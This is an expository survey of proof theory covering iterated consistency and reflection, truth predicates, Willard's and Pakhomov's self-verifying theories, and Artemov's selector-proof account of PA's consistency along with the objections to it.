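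In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently analysed a richer kind of autonomous progression, in which the theories also gain new levels of sets. It stops at a larger ordinal, called Γ₀.

All the stages of an autonomous progression together form one theory U with computable axioms. If every stage is sound, then Con(U), the statement that U is consistent, is true. But U doesn't prove Con(U), so no stage does, and the rule of the progression doesn't allow it to be added.

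### Is there a better recipe than adding consistency?

A recipe for strengthening a theory T might add a sentence weaker or stronger than Con(T) at each step. In *On the inevitability of the consistency operator*, Montalbán and Walsh (2017) consider the weaker recipes and show that, under a natural condition, what they add cannot always be weaker than Con(T).

A sentence φ represents the theory EA + φ, and Con(φ) expresses the consistency of that theory. One sentence implies another if EA proves the implication, and the implication is strict if the converse fails. A recipe is a computable function f from sentences to sentences. It is monotone if f(φ) implies f(ψ) whenever φ implies ψ, so strengthening a theory never weakens the result.

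Their theorem concerns any computable monotone f that meets two conditions for every consistent φ:

- φ ∧ Con(φ) implies f(φ).
- f(φ) strictly implies φ.

For every true φ, there is then a true ψ that implies φ and for which f(ψ) is equivalent to ψ ∧ Con(ψ), so f adds only the statement that ψ is consistent. So no computable monotone recipe always produces a statement strictly between φ and φ ∧ Con(φ) in strength.

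The proof is short. Let φ be true, and let χ be the sentence "no consistent ζ implies f(ζ)", which is true by the second condition. Let σ be φ ∧ χ, and let θ be

σ ∧ (f(σ) → Con(σ)).

This sentence is true, because σ is true and therefore consistent.

1. Since θ implies σ, f(θ) implies f(σ) by monotonicity. Since f(θ) also implies θ, it implies Con(σ).
2. By χ, if σ is consistent, it does not imply f(σ). So σ ∧ ¬f(σ) is consistent. This sentence implies θ, so θ is consistent too.
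3. f(θ) therefore implies θ ∧ Con(θ). The first condition gives the converse, so the two are equivalent, and θ is the ψ we wanted.

The result fails without monotonicity. Volodya Shavrukov and Albert Visser found a computable recipe that always gives a sentence strictly between φ and φ ∧ Con(φ) in strength, and gives equivalent results for equivalent sentences.

Another apparent counterexample is the "slow consistency" of Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. It states that for every x, if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at x, then the part of PA with induction for Σ_x formulas is consistent. PA cannot prove that the function always has a value, and adding slow consistency to PA gives a theory strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). But if φ implies that the function always has a value, the slow and ordinary consistency of φ are equivalent, as the theorem leads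 us to expect.

*A note on the consistency operator* (2019) strengthens the theorem for computable monotone recipes whose outputs have bounded complexity. Beyond some true sentence, such a recipe either never adds anything or always adds at least consistency. Walsh hoped for a similar gap between one round of consistency and two, but showed in *Evitable iterates of the consistency operator* (2022) that there isn't one, because some computable monotone recipes never settle into being either as weak as one round or as strong as two.

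Montalbán and Walsh show that adding 1-consistency to a theory is eventually stronger than any fixed computable iteration of consistency. For each suitable name of an ordinal α, there is a true sentence such that the 1-consistency of any theory proving that sentence implies the theory's consistency iterated α times. The restriction to such theories is needed because adding 1-consistency to EA itself yields only the Π1 theorems already provable by iterating consistency finitely many times.

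### Adding a truth predicate

A different upgrade adds a symbol True to PA, with axioms that determine the truth of a sentence from its parts. An equation is true if both sides have the same value, a negation is true if the negated sentence is not, and "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every number n. These axioms apply only to sentences in PA's original language, so the liar sentence doesn't produce a contradiction. Logicians call the theory CT⁻, for "compositional truth". The minus sign means that induction applies only to formulas without the new symbol.

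The usual argument that PA is sound doesn't work in CT⁻. In that argument, the axioms of PA are true and its rules lead from truths to truths, so every theorem is true by induction on the length of its proof. This induction is about a property defined with True, and CT⁻ doesn't allow induction for such properties.

CT⁻ is conservative over PA, meaning that it proves no arithmetical sentences that PA doesn't already prove. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) credits Ali Enayat, Visser and Graham Leigh with showing that this remains so even after adding a principle that says PA's induction axioms are true. So a theory can have a truth predicate and prove that PA's axioms are true without proving that PA's theorems are true.

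Adding a little induction changes this. Let CT₀ be CT⁻ plus induction for formulas that may contain True but have only bounded quantifiers. CT₀ proves the single sentence "every theorem of PA is true", called global reflection. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) reports that adding global reflection to CT⁻ gives a theory equivalent to CT₀. It also reports Henryk Kotlarski's result that the arithmetical theorems of CT₀ are exactly those of R₀, R₁, R₂, ... together, which amount to ω rounds of uniform reflection.

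The rounds come from repeating one argument in CT₀, which proves that whatever follows from true sentences is true. All theorems of PA are true, so every instance of reflection for PA is true. These instances are the new axioms of R₁, so all theorems of R₁ are true, and therefore so is every instance of reflection for R₁. The same reasoning applies to R₂ and to each finite stage after it.

*Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) similarly proves that a theory of truth over ZFC has the same purely set-theoretical consequences as an iterated reflection scheme. One can also add a second truth predicate for sentences that contain the first, then a third, and so on. *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019) relates these hierarchies of truth predicates to iterated reflection. Adding a truth predicate thus takes many steps at once, but like reflection,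 the predicate has to come from outside PA, because CT₀ proves Con(PA).

### Sequences in which each theory certifies the next

In all the progressions so far, later theories prove things about earlier ones. A system that replaces itself would need the reverse, with each theory proving its successor reliable. One design for self-modifying agents uses an infinite descending sequence of such theories. Whether a computable sequence of this kind exists depends on what each theory proves about the next, and how uniformly. The second and third rows of the table are new, and the other rows restate earlier results.

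| Each theory proves that the next is | The theories are | Infinite computable sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Sound | Yes (Friedman, Smoryński, Solovay) |
| Consistent, and EA proves that this holds at every step | Consistent | No |
| 1-consistent | 1-consistent | Yes (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
| 2-consistent | 2-consistent | No |
| Reliable in the sense of uniform reflection, instance by instance | Consistent | Yes (Visser) |

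The uniformity condition in the second row is that EA proves the general statement

for every x, T_x proves Con(T_(x+1)).

Without the condition, each theory T_n must still prove Con(T_(n+1)), but EA need not prove that they all do. Pakhomov and Walsh give a new proof that no infinite sequence meets the condition. Let D be the statement that some computable sequence of extensions of EA meets the condition and has a consistent first theory, T₀. We reason in EA + D and remove T₀ from the sequence. T₀ proves that T₁, the new first theory, is consistent. Because T₀ contains EA, it also proves that each theory in the shortened sequence proves the consistency of the next. T₀ therefore proves D, and since T₀ is consistent, so is EA + D. This shows that EA + D proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false.

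The sequence in the third row shows how a descent can avoid this argument. Its nth theory is EA plus the following sentence φ_n:

Some number p codes a proof in IΣ₂ of a false Σ1 sentence, and the 1-consistency of EA holds through p − n rounds of iteration.

IΣ₂ is PA with induction restricted to Σ2 formulas. It is sound, so no such p exists and every φ_n is false. Still, no φ_n implies a false Π2 sentence, much as PA + ¬Con(PA) proves no false Π1 sentence.

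For each particular n, EA can check the first n numbers and prove that p, if it exists, is greater than n. So at least one round is left, and the nth theory can use it to prove that the next theory is 1-consistent. But EA cannot prove that p is greater than every n, because p, if it exists, is itself a number. The sequence can descend forever because it counts down from p, which does not exist, and this is also why it fails the uniformity condition.

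For 2-consistency, the argument works even without the condition. If there were an infinite computable sequence, "for every x, T_x proves that T_(x+1) is 2-consistent" would be a true Π2 sentence. A 2-consistent T₀ might not prove this sentence, but it would be consistent with it, by the definition of 2-consistency. The argument about the shortened sequence requires only that consistency.

Some infinite sequences of this kind exist if they don't have to be computable. Łełyk and Walsh show how complex the formula defining the sequence must be when each theory uses it to prove that the next theory is 2-consistent. If the formula states which sentences are axioms of the nth theory, it can be Π1 but not Σ1. If it instead picks out a program that lists those axioms, it can be Π2 but not Σ2.

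With a still stronger guarantee, it no longer matters whether the sequence is computable. Pakhomov and Walsh consider extensions of ACA₀ whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true. There is no infinite sequence of these theories in which each proves that all Π¹₁ theorems of the next are true.

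## Which theories prove their own consistency, and what do they give up?

Adding consistency or reflection to PA again and again never produces a consistent theory that proves its own consistency. A more direct idea, which goes back to work by Stephen Kleene in 1938, is to add one axiom about the very theory that contains it:

This theory, including this axiom, is consistent.

A theory can be extended with an axiom stating that the extended theory is consistent, because the diagonal lemma supplies such a self-referential sentence. The extended theory then proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom.

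Let κ be the axiom for PA, so that PA proves κ ↔ Con(PA + κ). PA + κ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬κ. So ¬κ, like Henkin's sentence, is equivalent in PA to its own provability. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬κ, so PA + κ is inconsistent.

### What a proof of one's own consistency is worth

PA + κ proves its own consistency only because it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A theory's proof of its own consistency is therefore not evidence that the theory is consistent, and if the theory contains PA, the proof is a sign of inconsistency. A weaker theory that proves its own consistency may be consistent, but we need a separate argument to show this.

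A theory's proof of its own consistency is informative only if it stays within a part of the theory that we already trust more than the rest. Hilbert hoped to find such proofs, but this fails for theories that contain PA.

The computer scientist Dan Willard spent decades looking for theories weak enough to stay consistent when Kleene's axiom is added. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The first condition is easy to meet, so most of the work goes into ensuring the second.

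### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Willard starts with a theory A that extends PA and builds a weaker theory, IS(A). The language of IS(A) has subtraction, division and a few other functions whose values never exceed their largest input. It expresses multiplication as a relation between three numbers. For nonzero x and y, "z is the product of x and y" means that z/x rounds down to y and (z − 1)/x rounds down to less than y.

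IS(A) can therefore state and prove that if z is the product of x and y, then z is also the product of y and x. It lacks the axiom that any two numbers have a product. In logicians' terms, IS(A) does not prove that multiplication is a total function.

IS(A) has four groups of axioms:

- Names for all the numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., with axioms that fix their values.
- Basic laws, including the axiom that any two numbers have a sum.
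- For each Π1 sentence φ, the axiom "if A proves φ, then φ".
- Kleene's axiom, for a restricted method of proof.

The third group of axioms lets IS(A) prove every Π1 theorem of A, rewritten with multiplication as a relation. It also lets IS(A) prove that A is consistent, which A itself does not prove. Since 0 = 1 counts as a Π1 sentence, the group includes the axiom that if A proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. IS(PA) therefore proves Con(PA).

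The axioms in the third group are true only if A's Π1 theorems are true, which has to be assumed from outside. If A contains PA, this amounts to assuming that A is consistent. Willard proves that IS(A) is consistent under this assumption, so IS(PA) is consistent if PA is. But we believe IS(PA) is consistent because of Willard's theorem and our confidence in PA, and Kleene's axiom gives us no further reason to believe it. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) compares the axiom to an instinctive faith in one's own consistency and acknowledges that this is less than a proof.

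The third group contains infinitely many axioms. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, replaces them with finitely many. The resulting theory proves a coded counterpart of each Π1 theorem φ of A, but it may be unable to prove that the counterpart is equivalent to φ, although PA can.

### Why Kleene's axiom is harmless here

The argument is easiest to follow for a second theory, ISREF(A), which permits ordinary proofs with modus ponens (the rule that infers B from A and "if A then B"). It drops the axiom that any two numbers have a sum, and does not prove that every number has a successor. It still has a name for each particular number. In place of Kleene's axiom, it has a stronger axiom for each sentence ψ:

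If a proof of ψ in this theory mentions only numbers up to j, then ψ is true in the finite structure {0, 1, ..., j}.

Taking ψ to be 0 = 1 yields the theory's own consistency. Willard proves ISREF(A) consistent by looking for a smallest counterexample.

1. Suppose ISREF(A) is inconsistent although A's Π1 theorems are true. The other axioms are true, so one of the new axioms is false. Some proof p of a sentence ψ then mentions only numbers up to i, but ψ is false in {0, ..., i}. Choose an example with the smallest possible i.
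2. The other axioms used in p are true in {0, ..., i}. They are Π1 sentences, and their functions never lead from numbers up to i to a larger number.
3. Rules of inference lead from truths to truths in any structure. Since ψ is false in {0, ..., i}, p must use an axiom that is false there, and by step 2 it is one of the new ones.
4. A new axiom that is false in {0, ..., i} supplies another proof, of a sentence φ, that mentions only numbers up to some j smaller than i, although φ is false in {0, ..., j}. This contradicts the choice of i.

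Step 2 would fail if the theory had the axiom that every number has a successor, because i has no successor in {0, ..., i}.

IS(A) has total addition and restricts the method of proof instead. Its consistency axiom covers proofs by semantic tableaux. A tableau proof of φ starts from ¬φ and breaks sentences into their parts, splitting into two branches at each "or". The proof is complete when every branch contains a contradiction. This method has no modus ponens, so one cannot prove a lemma and then use it in the same proof.

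Suppose y is the smallest code of a tableau proof of 0 = 1 in IS(A). The proof has only about log₂ y bits, which limits how many new numbers it can introduce. Each new number is at most the sum of two earlier ones, so the largest number at most doubles at each step. Willard calculates that every number in the proof stays below y. Kleene's axiom is true below y, because y is the first counterexample to it. All the axioms are therefore true of the numbers in the proof, and by following true sentences down the tree we find a branch without a contradiction. So y does not code a proof of 0 = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

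This calculation fails if multiplication is total. Starting from 2, n doublings give 2ⁿ⁺¹, but n squarings give 2 to the power 2ⁿ. A short proof can therefore involve numbers larger than its own code, where Kleene's axiom might be false. Willard later showed that for every A that extends PA, the version of IS(A) with total multiplication is in fact inconsistent.

These theories escape Gödel's second theorem even though they allow self-reference. Kleene's axiom is self-referential, and Willard constructs a version of Gödel's sentence for such theories, but they cannot use that sentence as Gödel's proof does. One step of the proof turns a proof of a sentence into a longer proof that the sentence is provable. A theory can reproduce this step only if it can prove that there are numbers large enough to code the longer proof.

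### Where the boundary lies

Willard (2005), in *An exploration of the partial respects in which an axiom system*, showed that a theory with total addition can still prove its own consistency if modus ponens applies only to formulas up to about the level of Π1 and Σ1. This fails once Π2 lemmas are allowed. Let lemma i state that, for every v, the number 2^(2ⁱ) · v exists. Applying lemma i twice proves lemma i + 1, so a chain of n lemmas proves that 2^(2ⁿ) exists, which is the same growth as repeated squaring.

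A consistent arithmetic theory with unrestricted modus ponens cannot prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor. Robert Solovay proved this in 1994 by extending a theorem of Pavel Pudlák. Call v "small" if u + v exists for every u. Zero is small, and if v is small, so is v + 1. The sum of two small numbers is also small, because u + (v + w) = (u + v) + w. The theory thus has a class of numbers on which addition is total, although it may not prove that all numbers belong to it. Repeating the construction gives narrower classes on which multiplication and still faster-growing functions are total. The proof of Gödel's theorem then works for proofs whose codes belong to such a class.

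The table combines these results with later ones that Willard reports. "Yes" means that some consistent theories of this kind prove their own consistency for the stated method. "No" means that no consistent theory does so if it meets some mild conditions, such as proving the usual laws of addition and multiplication.

| Total operations | Method of proof | Self-verification? | Due to |
|---|---|---|---|
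| None | Unrestricted modus ponens | Yes | Willard |
| Successor | Unrestricted modus ponens | No | Solovay, extending Pudlák |
| Successor, addition | Tableaux, with or without Π1 and Σ1 lemmas | Yes | Willard |
| Successor, addition | Tableaux with Π2 and Σ2 lemmas | No | Willard |
| Successor, addition, multiplication | Unrestricted modus ponens | No | Pudlák |
| Successor, addition, multiplication | Tableaux | No | Willard, strengthening work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski |
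| Successor, addition, multiplication | Herbrand proofs | Yes, in unusual theories | Willard, using an observation by Leszek Kołodziejczyk |

Herbrand proofs replace each "there is" in the axioms with a function symbol. Kołodziejczyk pointed out that they can be exponentially longer than tableau proofs, which allows for the exception in the last row. In the theories in that row, the totality of multiplication is a theorem but not an axiom, so Herbrand proofs cannot use it as an intermediate step.

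Willard argues that engineers would hardly miss total multiplication. A self-verifying theory can prove that multiplication with rounding, as in a computer's floating-point arithmetic, always has a result. It can also treat the left and right halves of a product's digits as two total functions. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, describes the loss as the lack of short proofs that enormous numbers such as 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ exist. This description seems fair for calculations but understates the loss for logic. Statements about all proofs depend on functions that turn one proof into a much longer one, and a theory that cannot prove these functions total cannot do much of this subject's reasoning about proofs.

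### A set theory that proves its own consistency

Kleene's axiom makes Willard's theories look contrived. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, gives a more natural example with no self-referential axiom. It starts from a theory H about sets that come in levels, where each level contains all subsets of the one before. H has three kinds of axioms:

- Sets with the same elements are equal.
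- Any part of a set that a formula can define is also a set.
- Every set x has a lowest level that includes it, which the theory calls V̄(x).

The full theory, H_<ω, adds the axioms "0 exists", "1 exists", "2 exists" and so on, where each number is the set of all smaller numbers. It has no axiom that every number has a successor.

Any finite set of these axioms is true in some finite structure, while Q is true only in infinite structures. An interpretation of Q would use only finitely many axioms of H_<ω, so H_<ω does not interpret Q. This is how the theory avoids Pudlák's strong form of Gödel's theorem, by which no consistent theory that interprets Q proves its own consistency.

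The consistency proof relies on the fact that a proof with code p can use the axiom "n exists" only for numbers n smaller than p. Some finite level contains all these numbers and makes every axiom in the proof true, so the proof does not end in a contradiction. But such a level may have as many elements as a tower of p twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), and elementary arithmetic (EA) does not prove that all such towers exist. In H, however, the number p exists only if there are enough levels of sets below it, so a universe that contains p is already this large.

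Pakhomov makes this precise for a version of H with higher-order logic. That version proves a Π1 sentence exactly when EA proves it for every number x such that a tower of x twos exists. EA proves that no such number codes a contradiction in H_<ω. Pakhomov then extends the result to H, so H proves the consistency of H_<ω, a larger theory which adds the axioms that particular numbers exist.

### Formulas that say something else

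PA also proves some sentences that look like statements of its own consistency. Some of them use a kind of formula that J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936 to improve Gödel's first theorem, as *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) recounts. A sentence φ is provable in Rosser's sense if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, the sentences provable in this sense are exactly its theorems.

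PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. Let m be the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 1. PA can check that no number below m codes a proof of 0 = 1, and a proof with a larger code would not count because m already codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1. According to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), PA proves the corresponding consistency statement for every formula of Rosser's type, so none of these formulas meets both the second and third provability conditions.

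PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not provable from Feferman's cautious list of axioms. Yet *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that this list has exactly the same theorems as PA.

We can test such a sentence by asking whether it would be false if PA were inconsistent. Con(PA) would be. Rosser's version would still be true if every proof of 0 = 1 had a code larger than m. Feferman's version would be true in any case, because the list would stop before it became inconsistent. Neither sentence rules out a contradiction in PA, so their proofs give no reason to trust it. The consistency sentences of Willard and Pakhomov pass the test, since they would be false if their theories were inconsistent. (A different complaint, in *Provability of Consistency* (2026), is that Con(PA) is stronger than the property it is meant to express.)

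Another variant also passes the test. Pudlák proved that nearly every theory with finitely many axioms can define an initial segment of the numbers and prove that no number in it codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1. The segment contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so it contains every ordinary number, but the theory cannot prove that it contains all numbers. Pudlák also showed that a consistent theory containing Q cannot do the same for ordinary proofs with modus ponens.

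### Can a self-verifying theory approve a stronger one?

Self-verifying theories prove more reflection than Löb's theorem allows for PA. Willard's 2013 paper describes theories that prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" for every Σ1 sentence φ, including those they do not prove. They prove less for Π1 sentences. If "every u has property P" is provable, they can conclude that P holds of every u that is below the square root of some number, but they cannot prove that every number is below such a square root.

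Willard shows that no consistent theory T of this kind can prove the full reflection principle for Π1 sentences. Let θ be the Π1 sentence "T does not prove θ", and suppose T proves "if T proves θ, then θ". If T does not prove θ, then θ is true because that is what it states, and if T does prove θ, then θ is true by reflection. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves θ. T then also proves that θ is provable, which contradicts θ, so T is inconsistent. The last step requires T to verify one particular proof, but the argument does not use the second or third provability condition.

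The argument that a certified successor proves nothing new requires just as little. A theory needs only names for all numbers and the ability to check any particular proof, and Willard's theories have both. If one of them certifies that a successor is truthful about Σ1 sentences, the successor proves no Σ1 sentence that the original theory doesn't already prove.

The lemma about Π1 sentences says that if T proves U consistent, T already proves every Π1 theorem of U. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) notes that EA proves consistency equivalent to the truth of all Π1 theorems, so the lemma applies to any T that contains EA. The lemma's proof does not work in Willard's theories, because it requires T to prove that if a Π1 sentence has a counterexample, then U proves that it has one. If a theory proves that no Π1 sentence is provable together with its negation, and could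 also meet this requirement for itself, it would have the full Π1 reflection that Willard ruled out. A counterexample may exist even though the theory cannot show that there is a number large enough to code the proof that it exists.

The lemma still applies when T is strong and U is weak, and it shows that PA cannot justify a switch to IS(PA). IS(PA) proves every true Σ1 sentence, which is all the lemma requires of U, and PA can convert ordinary proofs into tableaux. If PA proved IS(PA) consistent, it would therefore prove all of IS(PA)'s Π1 theorems, including Con(PA).

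Self-verification also has to be set up again whenever the theory changes. If we add to IS(PA) the true axiom that any two numbers have a product, the new theory is sound as long as PA is. But Kleene's axiom still refers to the old IS(PA), so the new theory proves the old one's consistency rather than its own. If we rewrite Kleene's axiom to refer to the new theory, that theory becomes inconsistent.

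Replacing A with a stronger theory does preserve self-verification. For example, IS(PA⁺), where PA⁺ is PA + Con(PA), proves its own consistency and is consistent if PA⁺ is. But IS(PA) cannot prove that IS(PA⁺) is consistent:

1. Every axiom of IS(PA) is a theorem of PA⁺, in translation. PA⁺ proves that PA's Π1 theorems are true, and Willard's consistency proof is elementary enough to carry out in PA⁺.
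2. So if IS(PA) proved IS(PA⁺) consistent, PA⁺ would prove it too.
3. By the lemma, PA⁺ would then prove every Π1 theorem of IS(PA⁺), including Con(PA⁺). By Gödel's second theorem, PA⁺ would be inconsistent.

A self-verifying theory can thus prove itself consistent without being able to do the same for its natural successor.

Pakhomov's set theory H goes further and proves the consistency of a stronger theory, H_<ω, which contains all of H. H can even certify each new axiom, by proving that the axiom holds if it has a proof. For example, any number that codes a proof of "17 exists" is larger than 17, so if there is such a number, 17 exists. The usual argument that H must then already prove that 17 exists fails here. It requires checking the one-line proof from the new axiom inside H, and H cannot prove that there is a number large enough to code that proof. H_<ω adds the existence of particular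 numbers but no new Π1 theorems, at least for the higher-order versions of the two theories. H can certify the new axioms only because H itself leaves open whether numbers such as 17 exist.

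## Does a different definition of consistency remove the limit?

Gödel's second theorem is about one sentence, Con(PA). The logician Sergei Artemov argues that this sentence is stronger than what Hilbert meant by consistency, and that PA can prove what Hilbert meant. Artemov keeps PA's axioms, unlike Willard, and the ordinary definition of a proof, unlike Rosser and Feferman. He changes the form of the consistency statement, replacing the single sentence with an infinite series of sentences.

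### One sentence for each derivation

Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", so that Con(PA) is ∀x C(x). Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024; journal version 2025) defines the consistency of PA as the series C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., with one sentence for each possible derivation.

The argument for this reading is that PA fails to prove Con(PA) only because of structures like the one Feferman's interpretation produces, where an extra element beyond 0, 1, 2, ... makes Con(PA) false. This element does not code a derivation anyone could write down, because derivations are finite and are coded by ordinary numbers. Artemov (2019), in *Forward*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, compares appealing to such an element to declaring "x² + 1 has no real root" unprovable because i, which is not a real number,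 is a root.

Artemov also appeals to Hilbert's own method for proving consistency, which was to transform any given derivation into a form that clearly contains no contradiction, and to prove that the transformation always succeeds. This method deals with derivations one at a time and does not aim to prove ∀x C(x).

### Selector proofs

If PA is consistent, each C(n) is the true outcome of a finite calculation, so even Q proves it. Proving the sentences separately is therefore too easy to count as a consistency proof. Artemov also requires a proof in PA that all of them are provable. A selector proof in PA of a series F(0), F(1), F(2), ... has two parts:

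- **The selector** is a computable function s that turns each number n into a proof of F(n) in PA. Artemov uses primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute with loops whose length is fixed before they start.
- **The verifier** is a single proof in PA of the sentence "for every x, s(x) codes a proof of F(x) in PA".

Mathematicians already use selector proofs without calling them that. One example is the proof of complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA cannot state this principle in one sentence, because each formula ψ has its own instance. The textbook proof shows how to prove the instance for any ψ, by applying ordinary induction to the formula "ψ holds of every number below x". Artemov argues that anyone who rejects selector proofs must also deny that PA proves complete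 induction.

Another example is T_ω, the theory that combines all the finite stages of adding consistency to PA. Given a derivation in T_ω, we can find a stage T_n that contains all its axioms. Con(T_n) is an axiom of T_ω, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This is a selector proof in T_ω of T_ω's consistency, although T_ω does not prove the sentence Con(T_ω).

Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. Suppose PA proves that s(x) always codes a proof of F(x). For any particular n, we can compute s(n) and check whether it codes a proof of F(n). If it does, F(n) is a theorem. If it does not, PA can prove that it does not, which contradicts what PA already proved about s. PA is then inconsistent and proves every sentence, including F(n).

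### Artemov's proof for PA

One would like to argue that every line of a derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is not. PA can express this only with the formulas True_n, each of which defines truth for sentences with at most n quantifier switches. *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov's survey of November 2026, uses these formulas as follows.

1. Given a derivation D, compute a limit n that covers every formula in D.
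2. Prove in PA that every line of D is true in the sense of True_n, by the same kind of induction that PA uses for its finite parts.
3. PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so D does not end in 0 = 1.

Every step is mechanical, so a primitive recursive function can output the whole argument as a proof in PA for any given D. PA can also prove that the function does this for every D. Each derivation gets its own truth formula, because Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula that works for all of them.

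As D becomes more complex, the proof about D needs more of PA's induction axioms. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces fit into one finite part of PA, and PA proves that they do. Elijah Gadsby observed that when a selector proof of F(n) is compact, PA also proves ∀x F(x), because PA proves reflection for each of its finite parts. A compact proof of the series C(n) would therefore give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact consistency proofs.

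*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) compares selector proofs with ordinary proofs in PA using the ω-rule, which has one premise for each number. A sentence is a theorem of PA exactly when PA can verify an ω-rule derivation of it with height below ε₀. For selector proofs of a series F(0), F(1), F(2), ..., the corresponding condition is a derivation of ∀x F(x) with height at most ε₀, so selector proofs reach just one level higher.

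### From "provable" to "true"

The verifier in Artemov's proof establishes

for every x, PA proves C(x).

Con(PA) is the statement "for every x, C(x)", where C(x) means that x is not a proof of a contradiction in PA. To derive it from "for every x, PA proves C(x)", PA would need reflection, the principle that whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove an instance of reflection only for a statement it already proves.

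Artemov answers that a selector supplies an actual proof, not just the information that one exists. For any particular number m, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ" by checking m. Gödel noted this in a 1938 lecture, and Artemov calls it explicit reflection. It lets PA infer C(n) from "s(n) codes a proof of C(n)" for each particular n.

But PA could already prove each C(n) by inspecting n. The new result is that this works for every n, and PA cannot conclude from it that C(n) is true for every n. Explicit reflection doesn't help, because PA proves each of its instances separately but does not prove that they are all true. A rule that allowed the general conclusion would make PA stronger, since it would yield Con(PA). Artemov accepts this and does not propose such a rule (Bryan Ford's non-classical arithmetic has one). The disagreement is therefore about whether a proof that every C(n)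 is provable should be called a "proof of consistency".

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that it does, because consistency is equivalent to the series and PA can prove this equivalence. But the proof weakens the argument. It uses a truth formula for simple sentences to express "every sentence in the series is true" in PA, and shows that the resulting sentence is equivalent in PA to Con(PA), which PA does not prove. The series is weaker than Con(PA) only as a set of axioms, since adding every C(n) to PA does not let it prove anything new.

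### Objections from the mailing list

When Artemov first circulated the proof in 2019, several logicians objected on the same mailing list. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, argued that structures with extra elements have nothing to do with what Con(PA) means. Those structures explain why PA does not prove Con(PA), but the sentence is about the ordinary numbers, and it is true of them exactly when PA is consistent.

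Heck's test case was the Paris–Harrington theorem, a true statement about finite sets of numbers that PA does not prove. Like Con(PA), it is false in some structures that satisfy PA's axioms, yet nobody concludes that the usual formula misstates the theorem. If the extra elements in those structures don't count against that formula, it is hard to see why they should count against Con(PA).

Gadsby extends the parallel by showing that PA has selector proofs of the Paris–Harrington theorem and of Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers eventually reach zero, however large they become. Both theorems are standard examples of natural statements that PA does not prove. On the serial reading PA proves them, although its list of theorems has not changed.

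Timothy Chow complained that the idea is old. In *Forward*, Chow (2019) considers it tenable to count a scheme of proofs, one for each derivation, as a consistency proof. He thinks the option never became popular because people hesitate to treat infinitely many proofs as a single elementary one. Artemov answered that induction in PA is also a scheme, and nobody doubts that it belongs to elementary mathematics. The comparison is partly fair, but PA assumes its induction axioms, whereas a consistency proof is supposed to give a reason for trusting them.

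The objection that matters most for upgrades is Anton Freund's, which Artemov quotes in full in his 2019 reply, a post also titled *Provability of Consistency*. Freund held that Hilbert wanted consistency mainly because it guarantees the truth of Π1 theorems. The usual argument for this guarantee can be carried out in PA with Con(PA), but not with the series C(n), because nothing in PA guarantees that a supposed counterexample to a Π1 theorem is an ordinary number.

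Artemov called the mathematics correct but "not quite relevant", because the goal of Hilbert's programme in the 1920s was to prove that no derivation ends in a contradiction. He may be right about the history, but someone who replaces PA with a stronger theory wants to know whether the new theorems are true, and Freund's point still applies to that question.

### Contrived selectors

Another selector produces the right proofs for a bad reason. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a proof of C(x). If x does, the selector derives C(x) from the contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can easily verify that this selector always outputs a proof of C(x).

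Artemov agrees that this is formally a selector proof of the series, but denies that it proves consistency, because the selector would output a "proof" of C(x) even if x coded a contradiction. The survey therefore requires both an informal mathematical proof that no derivation ends in 0 = 1 and a formalisation of that proof in PA. The formalisation only checks that the informal proof uses no assumptions beyond PA's axioms. Artemov adds that the traditional view also needs informal judgement, since no formal test shows that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

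Heck had made a related point in 2019, in a thread called *Notes on “Artemov Consistency”*. By reasoning similar to that behind the contrived selector, even a weak arithmetic proves that every theory T containing Q, including the inconsistent theory PA + (0 = 1), proves each sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Artemov (2019) replied in the thread that this property was not what he had proposed. Heck (2019) answered that Artemov's argument is just an informal proof of the same property for PA.

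Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, tries to define more exactly which selectors should count. A proper selector must find the finitely many axioms used in a derivation, then use a proof that those axioms are consistent to conclude that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This excludes the contrived selector. Grobner shows that a theory has a proper selector if a computer can recognise its axioms and it extends either PA in the language of arithmetic or the set theory ZF in the language of set theory.

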